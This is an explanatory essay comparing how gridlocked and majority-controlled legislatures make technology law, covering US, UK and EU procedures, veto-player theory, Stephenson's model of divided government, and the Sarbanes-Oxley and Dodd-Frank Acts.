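# How legislative gridlock and strong majorities affect the quality of technology law

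## What legislative gridlock, strong majorities and the quality of a law mean

Legislative gridlock occurs when a legislature fails to pass a law on a matter that lawmakers widely say needs one, because people or parties who can each stop a bill cannot agree on its terms. Most lawmaking falls between gridlock and the opposite extreme, where one party has a majority strong enough to pass what it likes and its opponents can do little more than object.

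Legislatures have passed technology laws both under gridlock and with strong majorities. Some have written rules for personal data or artificial intelligence within weeks, with the votes of one party. The European Union has taken years over the same subjects, and the US Congress has argued about a general privacy law for years without passing one. Critics of haste expect the quick laws to contain errors, while critics of bargaining expect it to cause loopholes and delay. Testing either view requires a definition of quality that does not assume that speed or bargaining makes a law better or worse, and some knowledge of where a bill can be blocked.

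### How a bill becomes law in Washington, Westminster and Brussels

In the US Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate must agree to an identical text, which then goes to the president. After a member introduces a bill, a committee chair decides whether to take it up, and committees receive far more bills than they can pursue. In the House, a simple majority can set the terms of debate and pass the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains that no Senate rule lets a simple majority end debate on most questions, so opponents can hold up a bill indefinitely, which is called a filibuster. To end a filibuster, 16 senators file a motion, the Senate waits two days of session, and three-fifths of its members, usually 60 of 100, must vote to limit debate, a step called cloture.

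In practice, few senators need to make long speeches. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2019), floor time is so scarce that a bill's supporters often amend it just to avoid a threatened filibuster, and cloture almost always requires votes from both parties. The main exceptions are nominations and certain budget bills, which need only a simple majority (Mesa, *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, 2026). The president can still veto a bill that passes the Senate, and Congress rarely gets the two-thirds vote in each chamber needed to override the veto.

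The Senate elected in November 2026 shows that a large majority does not guarantee that a party can pass laws. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, their largest majority since 2009. Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026) reports that they disagree over whether to change the 60-vote rule, which they could do with 51 votes. But President Trump keeps the veto until January 2029, and Democrats would be 11 votes short of overriding it, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026).

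A British-style (Westminster) parliament puts far fewer obstacles in a government's way. The government normally has a majority in the elected House of Commons. A bill gets a formal first reading, a second reading on its principle, clause-by-clause work in committee, a report stage for further amendments and a final vote at third reading. It then goes through similar stages in the unelected House of Lords. For most government bills, the Commons votes immediately after second reading on a timetable that sets the date by which the committee must finish. The Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025) tells officials to expect the parties to settle that timetable privately beforehand, but a government with a majority can impose one. It cannot do so in the Lords, where it has no built-in majority. Peers can amend and delay a bill, though in most cases the Commons can override them after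 about a year.

In the EU, the European Commission proposes a law, and the elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must adopt the same text. No party controls either body. The Council usually needs the votes of 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the population. The treaties provide for up to three readings, but the institutions settle most contested proposals in trilogue, a closed negotiation among the three. Del Monte (2025) describes the working method in *Understanding trilogue*. Negotiators keep a four-column document, with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the emerging compromise. The rapporteur, Parliament's lead member on the proposal, heads its team and reports back to committee. Members of Parliament may still try to amend the result, but any change they adopt reopens the deal with the Council.

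Between 2019 and 2024 the European Parliament completed 415 files, 86 percent of them at first reading. It completed 118 files without a trilogue, and the rest took 973 trilogue meetings. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Co-decision procedure* (2024), first-reading laws in that term took an average of 15 months, and laws that went to a second reading took 37 months.

### Veto players, divided government and gridlock

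Political scientists compare different political systems by counting veto players, the people, parties or chambers whose refusal stops a law. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) distinguishes institutional veto players, which a constitution creates (the House, the Senate, the president), from partisan ones, such as the parties in a coalition government. By this count, the United States has many veto players and the United Kingdom has one. Large changes become impossible when veto players are numerous, far apart in their views and internally disciplined. Tsebelis calls the result policy stability and does not judge whether it is good, since that depends on whether the existing policy is worth keeping. Policy stability also protects new laws once they pass, because repealing a law takes the same agreement as passing one.

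Government is unified when one party controls every body whose consent a new law needs, which in US states is called a trifecta. It is divided when different parties control bodies that must all agree. In Washington, a party can hold the House, the Senate and the presidency and still need opposition votes to overcome a filibuster. *Divided Government, Legislative Productivity, and Policy Change in the US and France* (Baumgartner, Brouard and colleagues, 2012) therefore uses four grades. In a "strongly unified" government, the president's party has a House majority and enough senators to break a filibuster. In a "weakly unified" one, it has majorities in both chambers but too few senators to break a filibuster. The opposition controls one chamber in a "weakly divided" government and both in a "strongly divided" one. Of the 59 postwar years studied, 35 were divided, 18 weakly unified and only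 six strongly unified. What Americans call one-party rule in Washington therefore usually gives the ruling party much less control than a British prime minister with a majority has.

The same study found that more unified American governments passed a greater number of important laws, while the total number of laws hardly varied. A divided Congress can pass plenty of routine bills and still make no progress on privacy, so a count of laws enacted will not reveal that gridlock. When a bill fails because most lawmakers think no law is needed, the inaction is their decision rather than gridlock. Cases where both parties call for a law but want quite different ones are harder to classify. Whether the parties then agree that a law is needed is a judgment call, and the question comes up constantly in the AI debate in Congress.

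### Speed is separate from the size of the majority

Enactment time runs from a law's formal introduction to its final adoption. What counts as fast depends on the legislature. The UK has the clearest benchmark, because officials there work to customary intervals between stages, which the Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation* lists:

| Interval | House of Commons | House of Lords |
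|---|---|---|
| Publication to second reading | Two weeks | Two weekends |
| Second reading to committee | A week to ten days | 14 days |
| Committee to report | One week | 14 days |
| Report to third reading | Same day | Three sitting days |

Together, these come to roughly ten weeks, not counting recesses or the days the committees sit. The Cabinet Office warns its staff that these are minimums and that bills often take longer.

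A fast-tracked bill goes through every stage, with shorter gaps between them. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) uses a working definition from the Clerk of the House of Commons, which covers bills that the government tells Parliament must be enacted quickly and for which the government uses its control of parliamentary time. Practical signs of fast-tracking include all Commons stages in one day, two or more Lords stages in one day, and the recall of Parliament from recess. The committee admitted that fast-tracking varies by degree and that no definitive list of fast-tracked laws exists. It counted more than 30 over two decades, which one witness put at under five percent of all bills.

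A dominant party can move this quickly, but so can parties working together. Rogers (2026), in *Parliamentary Rules in Democratic Backsliding and Resilient Design*, describes governments in El Salvador, Hungary and Poland passing sweeping reforms in days under urgency procedures meant for crises. But the most common fast route in the US House, "suspension of the rules", limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds vote, so it suits bills that both parties already accept. In the UK House of Lords, a compressed timetable needs the consent of peers. The Institute for Government recounts that in 2019, British MPs opposed to leaving the EU without a deal twice fast-tracked bills against the government's wishes.

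The grid below therefore puts speed and party control on separate axes. Its columns show whose votes a law needed to pass, which can differ from who voted for it.

| | One party had the votes to pass it | Several parties had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Colorado's AI Act (2024): five weeks under a Democratic trifecta | Australia's minimum age for social media (2024): about a week, with opposition votes in the Senate |
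| **Slow** | Britain's Online Safety Act (2023): 19 months under a Conservative Commons majority | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (2016): more than four years of bargaining |

Contrary to the usual expectation, the government with the secure majority took far longer to pass its online safety law than the one that needed its opponents' support. The time between a bill's introduction and its passage also excludes preparation. British ministers published their plans for online safety in 2019, almost three years before they introduced the bill. A law can pass slowly after hurried drafting, or quickly after years of consultation, and people who call a law "rushed" do not always say whether they mean its drafting or its passage.

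### Four signs of quality

It has proved hard to establish whether rushing a law makes it worse. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that rushed legislation is "invariably bad", but its witness could name only one fast-tracked act that had turned out redundant or unworkable, the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. A government minister replied that some expedited laws had been very good, and a law professor conceded that the effect of scrutiny on quality is difficult to prove. Nobody in the exchange had defined a good law, which is part of the difficulty.

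The four signs of quality used here can all be observed after a law has passed, whatever process produced it. Rogers counts a proper process as part of quality, and there are sound democratic reasons for that. Doing so here would make the comparison circular, because a law passed in a hurry would score badly by definition.

**Durability** is the number of years a law's main provisions last before someone repeals, replaces, suspends or strikes them down. Its weakness as a measure is that survival partly depends on how hard repeal is, so a system with many veto players will keep good and bad laws alike. The Dangerous Dogs Act is still in force after 35 years. Witnesses to the Lords inquiry worried that emergency powers would remain in force long after the emergency. A law can also stay in force while changing circumstances reduce its effect, which political scientists call policy drift.

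**Calibration** is how well a law's duties match the harm it addresses and the costs it imposes. The natural way to test it is to compare later evaluations with the forecasts lawmakers had. Costs are much easier to measure than benefits, because a company can add up what it spent on lawyers and new software, but nobody can directly observe a data breach or fraud that the law prevented. People also disagree about what privacy or safety is worth, and later evidence will not settle that disagreement.

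A **workable text** is one that people can apply as written. Two useful measures are how often the legislature had to repair or postpone the law before its start date and how much of the law survived in court. Both are hard to compare between countries. Surviving in court is weaker evidence of a workable text in Britain than in the United States, because British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, while American judges can strike down a statute that violates the Constitution. A law that takes effect at once leaves no time for early repairs, and a delay may reflect successful lobbying more than bad drafting.

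The last sign is the **ability to cover new technology**. One test is whether regulators could apply the existing text to a product that appeared after the law passed, such as a chatbot. But vague laws do well on this test, because a duty to "act responsibly" covers every future invention even though it gives an engineer almost no guidance.

Durability is the easiest of the four to count, so it is also the easiest to rely on too heavily. A bad law can last because nobody can assemble the votes to repeal it, or because nobody enforces it and so nobody minds. Even a good law may be amended often to keep it up to date. Adding a newly invented practice to a list of prohibited ones is this kind of maintenance, whereas postponing a duty because no one could comply with it repairs a fault in the law. A simple count includes both as one amendment each, so one has to read each amendment before counting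 it for or against the law.

### What a handful of cases can show

The following sections compare laws on finance, data protection, online safety and AI. Most are paired with a law from the same field, so that both laws address a similar problem and face similar lobbies but were passed in different ways. But a European regulation and an Indian statute on personal data, for example, also differ in their courts, their regulators and the wealth of the companies they cover, and any of these differences could explain why one works better.

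The choice of cases is biased because all of these laws are prominent, and laws often become prominent by going wrong or provoking a fight. Uncontroversial laws that worked from the start attract few studies. Bills that never passed leave even less to examine, so the comparison should include the failed attempts in the US Congress. Several of the AI laws date from 2024 or later, which is too recent to know how long they will last.

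One good law passed quickly is enough to refute the claim that fast lawmaking invariably produces bad law. A detailed history of a law can sometimes trace a defect to a stage that legislators skipped, or to a concession that one veto player extracted. But a dozen laws can't show how often these things happen, or how much a typical law would have gained from another six months of debate.

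## Why each process might produce better or worse law

The argument over how hard lawmaking should be is much older than technology law. In 1787 and 1788, supporters of the proposed United States Constitution published *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays, several of which explain why a bill should need the consent of two chambers and a president. Critics have answered that a government able to act alone writes clearer laws and passes them in time. Dividing power makes new laws rarer and milder only under certain conditions, though nearly everyone on both sides has taken this effect for granted.

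### The case for friction

Madison, in *The Federalist 62* (1788), defended a second chamber as a remedy for the "facility and excess of law-making" in the American states. He argued that a large single assembly gives way to sudden passions and to leaders who exploit them. He added that its members come from private life, serve briefly and have little reason to study the laws, so they make mistakes in good faith. As evidence, he pointed to the many statutes that only repealed, explained or amended earlier ones.

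Madison also thought that constant change does harm even when each change is an improvement. Merchants will not put money into a new trade if the government may outlaw it before their plans are complete. Every new regulation also favors rich and well-informed people, who can follow the changes and profit from them. A modern version of this worry is that a large technology company can pay a compliance department to track new rules, while a start-up cannot. Madison conceded that a second chamber would sometimes do harm, but he thought the risk worth taking because the states suffered from too many laws rather than too few.

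Hamilton made a similar case for the president's veto in *The Federalist 73* (1788). He wrote that its main purpose was to let presidents defend their office against Congress, but that it would also stop some bad laws passed "through haste, inadvertence, or design". He argued that when more people in different situations examine a bill, the same passion or interest is less likely to have misled them all, even if the president is no wiser than the legislature. He accepted that a veto could stop good laws too, but thought the benefit of preventing a number of bad laws would outweigh the harm of losing a few good ones.

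That reasoning depends on each body judging independently. If one disciplined party ran the House, the Senate and the presidency, Tsebelis, in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), would count a single veto player, because a body that shares the others' views adds no constraint. American parties are less disciplined than that, so he still counts three under one-party control, though their views are similar. Hamilton's argument that stopping bad laws is worth losing some good ones also holds only if the existing law is tolerable. Hamilton and Madison were complaining about states with too many statutes. A new technology may have no specific rule at all, and a system that resists change will preserve that gap just as it preserves a good law.

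Veto-player theory explains the resistance to change without assuming that anyone is wise. A bill can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the existing law. Gilbert, in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* (2017), gives a simple example. Three legislators control a tax that stands at one percent, and they would prefer rates of two, ten and twenty percent. Under majority rule they may raise it to ten. If all three must agree, the legislator who prefers two percent will refuse that increase, and the tax will rise only to about two.

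Gilbert then supposes that all three come to want a slightly higher rate each year. The tax rises from two percent to three and keeps rising, but two of the three legislators remain dissatisfied throughout. Requiring unanimity has produced a law that is neither stable nor liked by most of them. Opinion about a fast-moving technology might well shift steadily in one direction too, and a legislature that has to bargain would then pass one small amendment after another and always lag behind opinion.

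Stability still helps anyone planning a long investment. Tsebelis cites research by Witold Henisz, who found higher growth and investment where the political system could not change the economic rules. But Tsebelis also expects judges and officials to make more of the rules when the legislature cannot act, so having many veto players in the legislature may leave more decisions to unelected people.

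### The case for strong majorities

Hamilton fiercely attacked minority vetoes in *The Federalist 22* (1787). Under the Articles of Confederation, which the Constitution replaced, nine of the thirteen states had to approve the most important measures. Hamilton argued that people adopt such rules for safety, but the rules let a small group dictate terms because the majority must give way to get anything done. The results, he wrote, were "tedious delays", intrigue and "contemptible compromises of the public good", and sometimes complete inaction. He added that a foreign power would find it cheaper to bribe the few people needed to block a decision than the many needed to make one. Domestic lobbies have the same advantage in today's Senate, where 41 members can keep a debate going.

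A compromise can also make a law less effective. *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?* (Stephenson, 2013) gives an example from the history of the US Clean Air Act. The most effective rule would cap emissions and let each plant comply in the cheapest way, which for most plants would mean burning cleaner fuel. To protect producers of dirty coal, legislators can instead require every plant to install particular equipment. The altered bill is easier to pass but reduces pollution less. A party with a large majority can keep the simpler rule, but it can just as easily ignore a valid objection.

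Ackerman, in *The New Separation of Powers* (2000), explains why a Westminster government should care whether its laws work. British voters cast a single ballot, for a local member of Parliament, and the party that wins most seats governs. Its members cannot easily escape blame for an unpopular leadership, so the government wants its programmes to be working by the next election. Ackerman says this system produces more coherent programmes, but that one election can also end them. The electoral pressure to make laws work is probably weaker for technology law, because few voters choose a government for its rules on data or algorithms.

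Divided power can lead presidents to make policy alone, without the careful negotiation that its defenders hope for. In the deadlocks that Ackerman describes, presidents "solve" urgent problems by decree, and legislators are relieved to avoid the hard decisions. Each decree becomes a precedent for the next.

Removing vetoes can speed up legislation considerably. Until 1987, any member government could in practice block a law in the EU's Council of Ministers. That year, the Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting. Tsebelis recounts that hundreds of proposals followed and that the EU completed its single market within five years. This is good evidence that fewer vetoes allow more lawmaking, but it is little help in judging the quality of the laws.

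### Acting before a technology is entrenched

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can still steer it, but nobody knows which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are clear, companies have built their products around the technology and customers depend on it, so changing course is slow and expensive. Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for the related worry that technology changes faster than legislatures and regulators can respond. A government that can pass a law in weeks has a better chance of acting while a technology is still easy to change. If bargaining takes four years, the products the law was written for may be off the market before it passes.

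Legislating quickly solves only half of the dilemma, though, because the earliest laws are also the least informed. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues for restraint for this reason. Early rules may lock in early designs, discourage experiments and protect established companies, which are well placed to shape the rules. General laws on fraud, injury and contracts already apply to people who use AI, and courts can extend them case by case. If that is right, gridlock does less harm than it seems to. The argument is weaker for harms that general law handles badly, such as small losses to millions of people, none of whom loses enough to sue.

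A legislature that acts early therefore needs to be able to correct its mistakes. The better argument for a strong majority may be that a government with one can amend its own flawed laws without its opponents' consent. It must first admit the flaws, which governments are often slow to do. In a system with many veto players, a law passed during a brief period of agreement may keep its original wording long after people have learned more about the technology.

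Gridlock also exposes laws to policy drift, in which a law's effects change because circumstances change and the law does not. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) examines American social programmes, which researchers had considered stable because most had survived attempts to cut them. It finds that the programmes protected people less and less completely because they had not kept up with changes in the risks people faced. *Layering and Drift* (Farrell, 2005), a commentary on Hacker's work, notes that the many veto points in American government make it extremely difficult to abolish a programme openly. Opponents can get some of the same result by blocking updates, and voters may never notice because drift doesn't require a vote.

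The same thing can happen to a technology law. Suppose a privacy statute lists the types of record it protects. As companies collect new types, the statute covers a shrinking share of personal data. A minority too small to repeal the statute can therefore weaken it by blocking amendments to the list.

### A model in which dividing power produces extreme laws

Stephenson's model starts from the fact that veto players make a law harder to repeal as well as to pass. A party that expects its law to survive has less reason to make it acceptable to its opponents. In the model, party L wants a particular law and party R opposes it. L and R could also be groups other than political parties, such as everyone who wants strict rules for a product and everyone who would pay for them.

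| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| B | L's benefit from the law in the form it likes best | 10 |
| C | R's cost from that same version | 8 |
| T | The concession L writes into the law, measured by what it saves R | L chooses |
| λ | What each unit of concession costs L | 0.6 |
| KE | L's cost of enacting any law, in time and political effort | 1 |
| KR | R's cost of repealing it | 2 |
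| π | The chance that an election produces divided government | Varies |
| p | L's chance of being the winner if one party wins sole control | 0.5 |

Events happen in this order:

1. An election gives L sole control with probability p(1−π) and R sole control with probability (1−p)(1−π). Otherwise, government is divided.
2. L proposes nothing, or proposes the law with a concession of its choice.
3. If L has sole control, the law passes. If not, R must agree.
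4. A second election takes place, with the same odds as the first.
5. R can repeal the law if it now has sole control. Under divided government, L blocks repeal.
6. If the law survives, L receives B−λT and R loses C−T. L has also paid KE, whether or not the law survives.

The solution starts from the model's last stage. Suppose R has won sole control and L's law is in force. R loses C−T if it leaves the law alone and KR if it repeals it. R therefore keeps the law if the concession, T, is at least C−KR, which is 6 in the example. A smaller concession would be wasted, because R would repeal the law anyway.

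L therefore has three sensible choices when it has sole control. It can do nothing and receive 0. It can pass a "moderate" law, with a concession of 6, that R will never repeal. The moderate law is worth B−λ(C−KR)−KE to L, or 10−3.6−1 = 5.4. Or L can pass an "extreme" law with no concession, which survives unless R wins sole control at the next election. The extreme law is worth [1−(1−p)(1−π)]B−KE to L. "Extreme" means only that R gets no relief, and such a law could still be good.

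As π rises, a full takeover by R becomes less likely and the extreme law becomes a safer bet:

| Chance of divided government (π) | Value to L of the extreme law | Value to L of the moderate law | What L does with sole control | Expected policy cost to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5.4 | Passes the moderate law | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.4 | Passes the extreme law | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.75 | 5.4 | Passes the extreme law | 0.875 |

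At π = 0, L wins sole control half the time and passes a law that gives R a loss of 2, so R's expected loss is 1. At π = 0.5, L wins sole control a quarter of the time, but its law gives R the full loss of 8 and survives three times out of four, so R's expected loss rises to 0.25 × 0.75 × 8 = 1.5. At π = 0.75, L has sole control so rarely that R's expected loss falls below 1, even though the law is still extreme.

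When π reaches 0.28, L switches from the moderate to the extreme law, and R's expected loss jumps from about 0.7 to 1.8. It then declines, falling back below 1 at about π = 0.71. R therefore does worst when power is divided often enough to protect a law from repeal, but one party still sometimes wins full control.

In this example some law passes every time. When L lacks sole control, it offers R a concession of 8, which leaves R no worse off, and L still gains 4.2. But if enacting a law is harder, dividing power can produce laws that are both rare and extreme. With KE at 7 and everything else the same, a party in a one-party system (π = 0) passes nothing, because the moderate law would leave it 0.6 worse off and the risk of repeal makes the extreme law worse still. At π = 0.5, the extreme law is worth 0.5 to L, while a law that R would accept is not worth the effort. L therefore passes the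 extreme law one time in four, and otherwise no law passes.

Ackerman had earlier reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. An American movement may need to win elections for ten years or more before it controls every branch, and it may lose one within two years. It therefore rushes to pass everything its opponents had blocked, as the Democrats did after their 1964 landslide, and designs the laws to survive the next deadlock. For example, if it expects to keep the House more easily than the presidency, it may deny the president powers that would help a programme run. Ackerman also expects many grand symbolic statements, because the movement has no time to show voters results. Stephenson, by contrast, expects laws with large practical effects, since a party gains little by protecting a symbolic law from repeal.

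### How well the assumptions hold

The conclusion depends on π, and its value for a real country is uncertain. Baumgartner and colleagues' count of divided years would put π at about 0.59 for the postwar United States. Adding the years when the president's party held both chambers but could not break a filibuster raises it to about 0.9. If the other numbers stay the same, R's expected cost is about 1.3 when π is 0.59 and 0.4 when π is 0.9, compared with 1 in a one-party system. So in this example, whether American institutions make laws more or less extreme depends on how firmly the filibuster blocks the law in question.

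The claim that a one-party system encourages moderation holds only if the governing party fears losing. At π = 0, L prefers the extreme law once its chance of winning the next election exceeds 64 percent. A British government facing a close election therefore has much more reason to restrain itself than a party that has governed an American state for decades.

Stephenson also assumes that every version of the law costs the same to enact, but a strict technology law may provoke a larger lobbying campaign than a mild one. At π = 0.5 the extreme law is better for L by only 1.1, so L would choose the moderate version if the extreme one cost over 1.1 more to enact. The cost of repeal may also rise once companies have paid to comply, because some may prefer to keep a law that their new competitors must also obey. If KR rose from 2 to 5, a concession of 3 would be enough to protect the law, and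 L would choose the moderate version at π = 0.5 (7.2 against 6.5). More generally, when repealing the law costs R more than half as much as the law itself does, R's expected cost is always highest in a one-party system, as the traditional view holds.

In the model, election outcomes are random and the law does not affect them. Stephenson admits that this is least realistic for prominent issues, but argues that the effect would have to be large to change the result. In the example, at π = 0.5, passing the extreme law would have to cut p from 50 percent to below 28 percent before L preferred the moderate one, leaving aside the value L places on holding office. Few technology laws are likely to have that large an effect, though a ban on a popular product might.

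In the model, all the benefits and costs arrive after the second election, which is a more serious problem for technology law. This assumption is reasonable for a new regulator or a liability rule that will operate for decades, but not for a rule about a product that companies will replace in two years. If L received just 3 of its 10 units of benefit before the next election, whatever happened afterwards, it would prefer the extreme law even at π = 0 (5.5 against 5.4). The threat of repeal would no longer restrain L, and only a veto at the start could. Stephenson also excludes laws with sunset clauses, because their supporters have to win the argument again at each renewal.

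Both parties in the model know exactly what the law will do, but lawmakers rarely know this about a young technology. The model therefore leaves out the errors that worried Madison and the learning that Collingridge's dilemma calls for. It also measures only the harm to R, and a law that harms its opponents less is not necessarily better. With λ at 0.6, the moderate law's concession helps R more than it hurts L, and their combined gain, before the cost of passing the law, rises from 2 to 4.4. With λ at 1.3, the same concession would cut their combined gain to 0.2, much as the equipment rule in the coal example protected producers by making the law less effective. Whether bargaining improves a technology law depends heavily on what the parties trade. A longer deadline for small companies may do the public little harm, while an exemption for the riskiest product could defeat the law's purpose.

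### What each side predicts about technology law

If Madison and Hamilton were right, we should expect laws that one party passes alone to contain more mistakes. We should also expect legislatures to fix or postpone more of these laws before they take effect, and the next government to repeal more of them. Laws that several parties negotiated should last longer and give companies a steadier basis for planning. These predictions are based on how many independent bodies examined a bill rather than how quickly it passed.

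Defenders of strong majorities expect negotiated laws to arrive late, contain exemptions traceable to particular veto players, and become outdated because nobody can assemble the votes to amend them. They expect a government with a secure majority to write more coherent laws and update them sooner.

In Stephenson's argument, a governing party's choices depend on what it expects to happen next. A party that could lose everything at the next election should offer concessions even when it does not need its opponents' votes. A party that wins a rare spell of full control in a system where power is usually divided should pass an ambitious law and rely on future deadlock to protect it. The best evidence would be a law that the governing party softened without needing its opponents' votes, and that those opponents kept when they took power.

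How long a law lasts cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect negotiated laws to last. The content of later amendments is more informative. If a government with a strong majority has to delete a duty that nobody could comply with, the deletion supports Madison's view of hasty lawmaking. If it extends a working rule to a new product while a divided legislature elsewhere lets a similar rule become outdated, the contrast supports the defenders of strong majorities.

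## Financial reform: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Dodd-Frank Act

Two American financial laws provide a first test of these predictions. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after a series of accounting frauds, when Republicans held the House and the presidency and Democrats held the Senate. It passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the banking crash of 2008, when Democrats held all three. Neither law is mainly about technology, but researchers have had many years to study both, and one short section of Dodd-Frank gives people a right to electronic records of their own finances.

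### How the two laws passed

Enron, an energy trader that had hidden its debts in outside partnerships, went bankrupt in December 2001. Michael Oxley, a Republican committee chairman, introduced a bill in the House on February 14, 2002, and the House passed it in April by 334 votes to 90. The Senate committee led by Paul Sarbanes, a Democrat, approved his stricter bill on June 18. A week later WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted misreporting $3.8 billion of expenses, and opposition to the stricter bill collapsed. The Senate passed it by 97 votes to 0. On July 25, both chambers approved a final text based largely on the Senate's version, and President Bush signed it five days later.

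The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors. It stopped accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, required every member of a company's audit committee to be an independent director, and banned most company loans to executives. Chief executives must certify their company's accounts and can go to prison for certifying false ones. Section 404, which became the most disputed part, covers internal controls, the checks a company uses to catch errors and fraud in its accounts. Managers must assess these controls every year, and under section 404(b) an outside auditor must examine them too.

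Dodd-Frank met much more opposition. President Obama's administration published its plan in June 2009, and Barney Frank, a Democratic committee chairman, introduced the bill on December 2. The House passed it nine days later with no Republican votes. In January 2010 the Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat in a special election in Massachusetts, so they needed Republican help to end debate. Scott Brown, who won that seat, objected to a $19 billion levy on large financial companies, and negotiators removed it. They also let banks keep small stakes in hedge funds, which suited financial firms in Brown's state. Three Republican senators voted for the final bill.

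On the scale used by Baumgartner and colleagues, this was a weakly unified government, and the 60-vote rule let a few senators block legislation. *Dodd-Frank*, a paper from the University of Sheffield, concludes that the structure of American policymaking kept Congress from passing a more ambitious bill. It also finds that disagreements among financial companies made their opposition to a new consumer agency ineffective.

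That agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), writes and enforces rules for consumer lending and other financial services. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, funds it, so it does not depend on an annual vote in Congress. Dodd-Frank also set up a council to watch for threats to the whole financial system, moved much derivatives trading into clearing houses, and restricted banks from trading for their own profit. It placed banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision.

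| | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Dodd-Frank Act |
|---|---|---|
| Control of government | Divided | Unified, but short of 60 Senate votes at the end |
| Introduced | February 14, 2002 | December 2, 2009 |
| Signed | July 30, 2002 | July 21, 2010 |
| Final House vote | 423–3 | 237–192 |
| Final Senate vote | 99–0 | 60–39 |
| Length in the official statute book | 66 pages | 848 pages |

Dodd-Frank took about a year from Obama's plan to signature, which is the figure people often give. From introduction to signature, it took about two months longer than Sarbanes-Oxley, a small difference for a law nearly 13 times as long. The two laws differ much more in who voted for them than in how fast they passed.

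### Romano and Coffee on lawmaking in a crisis

In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, Romano (2005) compared four of the act's main duties with the research on whether such duties work: the rules on audit committees, consulting by auditors, executive loans and certification of accounts. Romano concluded that the research gave little support to any of the four, and much of it already existed when Congress was writing the law.

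In a condensed version, *Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Romano reports that no study had found a link between an audit committee's independence and its company's performance, whether measured by profits, share prices or the productivity of long-term assets. The dozen studies of misstated accounts are more relevant, because Congress was more worried about false accounts than weak profits, but Romano did not find consistent support for independent committees there either. Most of about two dozen studies found that consulting by auditors did not make audits worse. Some of the banned loans to executives had helped them buy their own company's shares, which gave them a stake in its success.

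Romano explains these choices by the politics of a crisis. Legislators must act before anyone has established what went wrong, so they use remedies that reformers have already proposed. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, had tried to impose the limit on consulting in 2000 but settled for a weaker rule after accounting firms lobbied Congress. The original proposal became law two years later.

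In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), Romano added that American institutions make such a law very hard to revise once the panic has passed. The paper proposes a sunset clause in every financial law that follows a crisis, so that Congress must review the law on a set date and vote to keep it. It also proposes letting regulators waive rules and try alternatives on a small scale. In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, Romano also traces that law's costly implementation to its political origins. Dodd-Frank called for regulators to write nearly 400 sets of rules, so Congress could hardly have known in 2010 what the whole law would require.

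In *Criticizing the Critics*, Brown (2006) conceded that Sarbanes-Oxley was unevenly drafted and had not gone through the usual vetting. But Brown thought that corporate governance had improved under it, and that many professors attacked it because it contradicted their view that companies need little regulation. Brown found that nobody yet had definitive data on whether particular provisions were worth their cost.

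Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, agrees that reform comes only after crashes, a pattern going back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720, but argues that reformers should use the moment. Investors are numerous, scattered and badly organized, while the financial industry is compact and well funded, so the industry wins in ordinary years. A crash gives ambitious politicians a reason to organize investors. Public attention then fades and lobbyists weaken the reform, often while regulators are still writing its rules. Coffee calls this cycle the "regulatory sine curve". He objects to sunset clauses because they would force a reform's supporters to win a second vote when they are weakest.

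The failed attempt to restrict consulting in 2000 fits both accounts. Romano can call the idea stale, and Coffee can answer that it was stale because a lobby had blocked it. They disagree about whether Congress makes better decisions after a crisis than during one. Congress has revisited both laws often enough to provide some evidence.

### What the internal-controls rule cost and achieved

In 2003 the SEC forecast that section 404 would cost each company an average of $91,000 a year, excluding auditors' fees. Two years later Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies and found that the first year of compliance had cost them $4.36 million on average. The comparison exaggerates the SEC's error, because these were large companies with average revenue of $5 billion and their figure included auditors' fees, but the error was still very large.

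Section 404 is under 200 words long, and much of the expense came from the detailed auditing standard that the new oversight board wrote to carry it out. The board reduced this expense in 2007, without any change to the statute, by replacing the standard with one that let auditors concentrate on the biggest risks. The average cost for companies under the full rule fell from $2.87 million a year to $2.33 million, according to an SEC staff study published in 2009.

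The benefits to companies and investors are harder to measure, because few listed companies of similar size were exempt from the rule. Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) used a delay that the SEC had granted to companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands. It compared companies just above and just below that line, which should otherwise be much alike. Iliev found that the rule roughly doubled audit fees for those just above the line. It also led them to report earnings more cautiously, as Congress intended. On balance, the rule reduced the market value of small companies. This is weak evidence about large companies, which can spread the fixed costs over more revenue. Share prices also leave out any benefit to people outside the company.

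Congress kept narrowing the rule. Dodd-Frank turned the delay for companies below the $75 million line into a permanent exemption from the auditor's examination. In 2012 a Republican House and a Democratic Senate passed the JOBS Act, which exempts most newly listed companies with revenue under $1 billion from the examination for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC also exempted many companies with revenue under $100 million. Managers at all these companies must still assess their own controls.

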